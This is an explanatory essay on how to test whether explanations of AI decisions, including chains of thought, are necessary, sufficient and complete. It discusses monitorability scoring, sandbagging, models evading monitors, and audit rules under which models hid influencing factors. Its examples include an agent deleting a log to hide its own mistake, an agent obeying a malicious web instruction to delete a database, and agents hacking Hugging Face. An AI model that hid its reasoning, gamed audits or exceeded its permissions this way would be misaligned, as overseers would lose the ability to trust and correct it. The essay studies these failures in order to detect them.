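For Guan and colleagues, a chain can be monitorable without fully describing the computation. For example, a model doing a long multiplication may skip the step 2 × 2 = 4, and a monitor that knows this fact can still follow the work. They use three kinds of tests. Intervention tests change something in the prompt and check whether a monitor can detect the change's influence. Process tests check whether a monitor can find a valid route to a correct answer in the chain. Outcome-property tests check whether a monitor can detect a property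 of the output, such as cheating on a programming task.

For the intervention tests, OpenAI combines the score based on R with a penalty for false alarms:

overall score = score × √( specificity with the change × specificity without it )

Specificity with the change is the share of responses without the target behaviour that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged. Specificity without the change is the share of all responses to the original prompt that it leaves unflagged. Including specificity in the score penalizes a monitor that flags everything. Bürger and colleagues leave this penalty out because they can't be sure that any response was free of influence. For example, a patient's sex might push a model towards a wrong diagnosis as well as the right one, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the patient's sex had no influence.

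OpenAI's tests cover larger models and behaviour closer to what developers fear, including sandbagging, which is deliberately doing badly on a test. But they don't measure whether the model needed its chain of thought. So a low score could mean that the model was rationalising an answer it already had, or that it needed the reasoning but something influenced that reasoning without appearing in it.

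Dividing by R also makes the score unreliable when a change to the prompt has little effect. Late in one training run at OpenAI, the average effect of the change dropped towards zero, which made the sandbagging score appear to fall, as though the model had learned to hide what it was doing. Many of the remaining wrong answers were not the ones the prompt had encouraged, so the monitor had little sandbagging left to detect. Guan and colleagues now select cases on one part of the data and score them on the rest, much as Bürger and colleagues do. They also withhold a result if fewer than a tenth of the cases show a clear effect, which removes the apparent fall.

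OpenAI reports these scores in its reasoning models' system cards, and other researchers have begun to use the tests. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found that DiffusionGemma was about as monitorable as the corresponding Gemma model, even though its chains of thought were shorter and shorter chains are generally harder to monitor.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that models of the Astra class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions, mainly when testers instruct them to. It adds that this risk may be largely limited to tasks that require less reasoning. That would fit Emmons and colleagues' explanation, but the risk it describes is deliberate evasion. In the thyroid study, the patient's sex influenced the model's diagnoses without appearing in its reasoning, even though nobody had told the model to hide anything.

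## Which standard each kind of oversight needs

No list of factors in the eight cases was sufficient, necessary and complete at once. The table shows which standard each kind of factor met, and why it failed the other or met it only in part.

| Factors under test | Standard they met | What defeated or limited the other |
|---|---|---|
| A group's name in a post (Balkır and colleagues) | Sufficiency: one abuse classifier usually flagged "Muslims" in any context | Hostile wording without the name was often enough too |
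| The three factors a language model cites (Pawar and colleagues) | Both, but only in part | The two scores ranked factors differently, and some uncited factors scored higher |
| 26 heads that choose a name in GPT-2 (Wang and colleagues) | Sufficiency: 87% of the model's score | Backup heads: removing the three name movers cost about 5% |
| Single layers and heads (McGrath and colleagues, Rushing and Nanda) | Necessity, often weakly | Self-repair hid much of each part's effect; there was no keep-only test |
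| Inputs to gates inside GPT-2 (Chen and colleagues) | Necessity at AND gates, sufficiency at OR gates | Redundancy at OR gates, joint need at AND gates |
| Circuits for six tasks (Li and Subramani) | Necessity, for most tasks | There was no keep-only test, and other tasks needed many of the same parts |
| Steps in a pruned chain of thought (Yu and colleagues) | Both, measured against the right answer | A step the model had used could drop out if another route also worked |
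| A patient's sex in a diagnosis (Bürger and colleagues) | Necessity, in a share of right answers | The chain of thought hardly ever credited it, so the written explanation was incomplete |

Redundancy and backups explain much of the last column. They make real causes look unnecessary, and they let an explanation pass a keep-only test even when it includes only one of the routes.

A positive result from either test is therefore more informative than a negative one. If removing a factor changes the decision, the factor mattered, at least relative to what replaced it, but a factor whose removal changes nothing may still have produced the decision. Whether it is worse to overstate a factor's role or to miss it depends on what the explanation is for.

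### Watching for warning signs

A monitor that reads a model's reasons to spot trouble needs those reasons to include every factor that had a real influence on the decision. Missing one may let harmful behaviour through, while an unnecessary warning usually just takes some time to review.

Suppose a coding agent deletes a log file because the user asked for a tidy folder and because the log records the agent's own mistake. Either reason alone would have led it to delete the file. The user's request is therefore a sufficient explanation, and hiding the mistake was not necessary for the deletion. An explanation could meet either standard and still omit the reason the monitor is looking for.

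The monitor therefore needs a complete explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets a similar standard, under which an explanation is faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combine.

Short lists of top reasons fall well below this standard. In a small pilot, Pawar and colleagues had GPT-5.4, with reasoning switched off, rank all the risk factors in 40 prompts. Factors ranked fourth had an average necessity of 0.667, compared with 0.202 for those ranked third. A list of three would have left out the fourth-ranked factors, though their average may rest on few cases because each prompt contained only three or four risky passages.

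A monitor also cannot assume that a chain of thought is complete because the model needs it. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested five kinds of hint at three levels of difficulty. It found that the relationship between needing the chain and concealing the hint varied with the task and the model.

A complete list of the influences on a decision would include so many slight ones that the important ones would be hard to find. A monitor can limit the list by type, for example by looking only for signs that the model is hiding something or gaming a test.

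### Contesting a refusal

Someone refused a loan usually wants to know what would change the decision. Suppose the lender with the rule "guarantor OR (income AND history)" refuses an applicant who has no guarantor, a low income and a bad credit history. "No guarantor and low income" is a sufficient explanation, because the lender refuses everyone with both. But if the applicant finds a better-paid job, the lender will still refuse because of the bad credit history.

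The applicant needs to know the flipping sets: finding a guarantor, or improving both income and history. The serious error here is advice that doesn't work. Giving only one flipping set may not be enough, because the applicant may not know anyone who could be a guarantor.

US law does not require lenders to give this information. Lenders must state their principal reasons for a refusal, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, describes ways to choose them. A lender that uses a points system may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants. It then names the factors with the largest shortfalls.

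Suppose the pass mark is 100, and applicants who only just pass average 40 points for income, 40 for credit history and 20 for length of residence. A refused applicant has 25, 30 and 15, a total of 70. Income has the largest shortfall, so it is the first reason on the notice, but raising it to the average would bring the total only to 85. Closing all three gaps would bring it to 100. If the lender instead compared the applicant with the average for all applicants, closing every gap might not be enough, because the average applicant may fail.

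The notice may say "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

It is stricter about accuracy. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered, and the lender can't leave out a principal one. If a factor such as a past bankruptcy triggered an automatic refusal, the lender must name it. That factor is sufficient for refusal but may not be necessary, since the applicant might have scored too few points anyway.

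The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists a 2022 circular, withdrawn in May 2025, on how these duties apply to complex algorithms. The regulation itself still applies, and according to NCLC, a US consumer law organisation, the bureau did not question the circular's content in its withdrawal notice.

The EU's AI Act also doesn't require an explanation to identify a change that would have flipped the decision. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the "main elements" of the decision. This right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

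It is unclear whether this right already applies. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that a later reform postponed the obligations for Annex III systems to December 2027. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests the right took effect in August 2026. But the right depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the rules for that classification are in Section 1 of Chapter III.

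Finding a change that would flip the decision is also the wrong standard for some complaints. Alice, the woman with bad credit in the example from Urbaniak and colleagues, would have had to change both her gender and her credit to get the loan. To show discrimination, she needed to know that the bank had rejected her for being a woman.

BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, argues for this broader kind of explanation in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It wants Article 86 explanations to let people recognise violations of their rights. It cites *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in which the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data protection law requires companies to explain the procedure and principles behind an automated decision. A person who complains of discrimination therefore needs an explanation closer to the monitor's standard than to a flipping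 set.

### Removing a behaviour

An engineer who wants to remove a behaviour has to break every route to it, including backups that are idle until the main route fails, such as GPT-2's backup heads. The engineer therefore needs a jointly necessary set that includes these backups, and has to test the altered model to confirm that none were missed.

This set doesn't have to be a complete explanation. If two parts feed an AND gate, removing one is enough to disable the gate, and each extra part the engineer removes may damage something else.

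The most serious error is to think a behaviour is gone when it returns by another route. Damage to other abilities can be almost as serious. Li and Subramani warn that controlling a model through circuits is imprecise, because removing a circuit made of whole components often hurts other tasks as much as the task it was found for. They suggest that methods for editing facts may have the same problem if they change weights that many tasks share. Their results apply less directly to methods that adjust a particular direction in the model's internal state instead of removing whole components.

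### Certifying future behaviour

A certifier has to predict what a system will do with untested inputs. That requires a condition that guarantees the behaviour across a stated range of inputs, such as "every applicant with a guarantor gets the loan". The condition leaves out income and history, but the guarantee holds even if those provide another way to be approved. Knowing that a guarantor was necessary for one applicant's approval gives the certifier little basis for predicting the next applicant's outcome.

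The serious error is an exception, because one refused applicant with a guarantor would make the certificate false. Testing can put an upper limit on how common exceptions are but can't rule them out. If 3,000 randomly chosen cases produce no exception, the certifier can be 95% confident that exceptions make up less than about one case in 1,000, as long as future cases come from the same population. The certificate covers only applicants with a guarantor, so the certifier should report how many cases it leaves out.

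Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that explanations of single decisions can't support this kind of prediction. They accept that counterfactual explanations help the people whom a decision affects. But they say such methods miss mistakes like that of CLIP, an image model that would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a "phone" label on it. Ordinary reliability tests had not predicted this mistake. Researchers could explain and predict it after they found neurons that respond to both images and written words.

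Explanations of single decisions have some predictive value. They helped the predictors that Mayne and colleagues tested, but about 7% of the explanations from leading models misled every predictor, which is far too many for a guarantee.

### Investigating an incident

An incident investigator needs to know what caused the harm on that occasion, even if something else would have caused the same harm later. Suppose an agent deletes a customer database after reading a malicious instruction on a web page, and a faulty script would have deleted the same database an hour later. Under the but-for test, the instruction was not a cause, because the company would have lost the data anyway. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the investigator can hold fixed the fact that the script did not delete the data. The database would then have survived without the instruction, so the instruction was a cause.

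The serious errors are clearing the actual cause because a substitute was available, and blaming the substitute. If the agent and the script had deleted the data at the same moment, both would belong in the report. Experiments that change only the agent's input can't show whether the agent, the script or both deleted the data, so the investigator needs logs and, if possible, saved internal states from the original run.

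Repeated runs of a language model can't replace these records, because the runs show only how often a factor makes a difference. For example, the thyroid study's lower bound of 19% for the patient's sex would not show that the patient's sex probably influenced a particular answer.

Failed safeguards need a separate finding from the one that explains the model's decision. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI said its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. This but-for claim about a missing safeguard matters for preventing another incident, but it doesn't explain why the agents acted as they did.

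### A checking procedure

The same checks can serve all five tasks:

1. Choose the replacement values before seeing any results, and preferably use two kinds. Run the unaltered input several times to see how often the decision changes by itself.
2. Run a removal test and a keep-only test on the named factors as a group, then on every available factor separately.
3. Remove pairs and larger groups, starting with factors that carry similar information or do similar work.
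4. Remove the named factors and test all the others again, because a backup may matter only then.
5. Run both tests on random sets of the same size and kind, and give the named factors credit only for the difference.

The choice of replacement can change what a test measures as well as the score. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes deleting steps, which tests whether a model needs its chain of thought, from inserting errors, which tests whether a wrong chain constrains what the model writes next. A model might answer correctly without a chain but still follow a wrong one.

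The second step covers every factor because checking only those that the model names can reward it for naming fewer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, study a model that reports an importance p, between 0 and 1, for each factor. An auditor replaces a factor n times, records the share of runs in which the answer changes, and penalises the model by the squared difference between p and that share. If Δ is the true share, the average penalty is

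(p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n

An honest report makes the first term zero but not the second, which comes from chance. With Δ = 1/2 and three replacements, the second term is 1/12. If the auditor checks factors in proportion to their reported importance, the model can avoid every penalty by reporting that nothing mattered. Adding a bonus for each reported factor that the auditor checks would reward the model for naming factors that had no influence.

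Zhang and colleagues recommend reserving some checks for factors chosen without regard to the report. If the auditor then checks the factor with Δ = 1/2, reporting 0 for it brings an average penalty of 1/3, compared with 1/12 for an honest report. When Zhang and colleagues explained the payoffs to five commercial models, the models almost always switched between hiding factors and reporting them as the audit rule changed. Models in ordinary use face no such payoffs, so hiding factors is mainly a risk if developers use the scores in training.

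However, Δ measures only individual necessity. For the approved applicant with a guarantor, good income and good history, Δ is zero for all three factors, so the best-scoring report would say that none of them mattered. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that changing one factor at a time misses interactions, and that there are too many combinations to test them all.

The full procedure is also expensive. Take the advisor task, with 18 fields, three named factors and three runs per test:

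| Check | Runs |
|---|---|
| Both tests on each field | 108 |
| Removing every pair | 459 |
| Both tests on the three named factors together | 6 |
| Retesting the other 15 fields without the named three | 45 |
| Both tests on 20 random sets of three | 120 |
| Total for one decision | 738 |

Testing every combination would take nearly 800,000 runs. Three runs per test also give only rough results, with a standard error of 0.29 if a factor changes the decision half the time. A hundred runs per test would reduce the error to 0.05 but raise the total to 24,600 runs. Inside a network there are even more combinations to test. Even GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads.

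The procedure can't prove that an explanation is complete. Suppose a decision has three routes, each needing two factors, and the explanation names one whole route. The explanation passes the keep-only test. Removing both of its factors doesn't change the decision, so the investigator knows that something is missing. But the fourth step finds nothing, because removing one more factor still leaves a working route.

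It also can't find factors that nobody thought to list, or show that the result holds for other inputs. The random comparison fails if the named set contains most of a model's parts, because too few remain to build a fair comparison set.

### An objection from neuroscience

Neuroscientists apply the same two tests to brains, but some doubt that necessity and sufficiency suit complex systems. Grace Lindsay argues this in *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study...*, published in The Transmitter. For example, researchers may call a structure in the brainstem sufficient for a mouse's cries, but the mouse also needs lungs and vocal cords.

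More fundamentally, experimenters rarely know the state of the circuits between the part they stimulate and the behaviour. Chemicals called neuromodulators can change that state, so two slightly different experiments may lead to opposite conclusions about the same part. Lindsay would prefer researchers to model the whole process that produces the behaviour.

*ApproxBrain* (2026) provides some support for this view. It searched a model based on a nervous system's wiring for small sets of neurons that could keep motor neurons oscillating. The best set had 155 neurons under one definition of success and 149 under another. Both included the same fixed group of 145, but the other ten neurons in the first set and four in the second were largely different. The set that counted as sufficient therefore depended on how the researchers defined the behaviour. The comparison is limited, because roughly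 one oscillating motor neuron was enough to meet the second definition.

Part of the objection is weaker for artificial networks because an investigator with full access can record every internal value and hold any of them fixed, which nobody can do with a living brain. Lindsay writes that "sufficiency is always a conditional claim", and the definitions used for models can include those conditions, such as the replacement values and the range of inputs. She also accepts that experiments that disable or stimulate parts of the brain remain useful.

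Lindsay mentions a proposal to replace "necessary" and "sufficient" with "indispensable" and "inducing". "Inducing" describes denoising well, since denoising brings an answer back while the rest of the network is still in place. But the new words don't solve the redundancy problem, because a redundant part is not indispensable either.

The objection is weaker for a refused applicant or an incident investigator, who can ask about one decision without a theory of the whole system. Certifiers and engineers need to know how a model will behave under new conditions, so the objection is stronger for them. Kästner and Crook reach a conclusion similar to Lindsay's and recommend studying complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, by working out how their parts function together.

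### What developers could disclose

Outsiders can run few of these checks on a commercial model, because developers often withhold the raw chain of thought and the model's internals. Davies and Bearman propose that developers regularly report five indicators of whether chain-of-thought monitoring still works:

| Indicator | What the developer would provide |
|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw chains of thought and relevant design details, for qualified outsiders |
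| Naturalness | An average score for legibility, from 0 to 4 |
| Faithfulness | Results from several kinds of test, before and after post-training |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviours that evade the monitor |
| Uplift | The monitor's performance with actions only, the chain only, and both |

Measuring uplift tests whether the monitor needs the chain of thought, by removing it, and whether the chain of thought is enough, by removing all the other evidence.

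Davies and Bearman want faithfulness tests for three failures. Hints and other cues can expose a rationalisation written for an answer the model already had. Altering the chain of thought can show whether its text matters to the answer. Paraphrasing it can reveal information hidden in the exact wording, because the model's performance should drop if the paraphrase removes that information.

Anyone who reports these tests should also give evidence of whether the model could answer without its chain. A test of the chain's necessity would have missed the failures in the thyroid study because the model needed its chain. A cue test could have caught them, but someone might have mistaken them for rationalisation.

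Models also differ in how much they need a chain of thought. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease" in monitorability and can do many more tasks without one. They also describe Greenblatt and colleagues' proposal that developers report a model's opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation it can do without interpretable intermediate steps. This would help outsiders judge which tasks a model might do without writing down its reasoning.

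Davies and Bearman examined disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026. All three companies reported uplift in full but gave only partial information on the other four indicators. Davies and Bearman conclude that full reporting is feasible because at least one company has reported something on each indicator. That seems right for the tests, but giving outsiders access to raw reasoning and design details carries commercial and security risks that publishing a score does not.

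They leave the choice of tests to developers so that developers can use the best available methods and have less opportunity to game a fixed benchmark. But two developers could then report very different faithfulness scores only because they used different replacements. Developers could still choose their own tests but publish with each score what they replaced, what they replaced it with, how many runs they used, whether they removed factors in groups, and how a matched random set performed.
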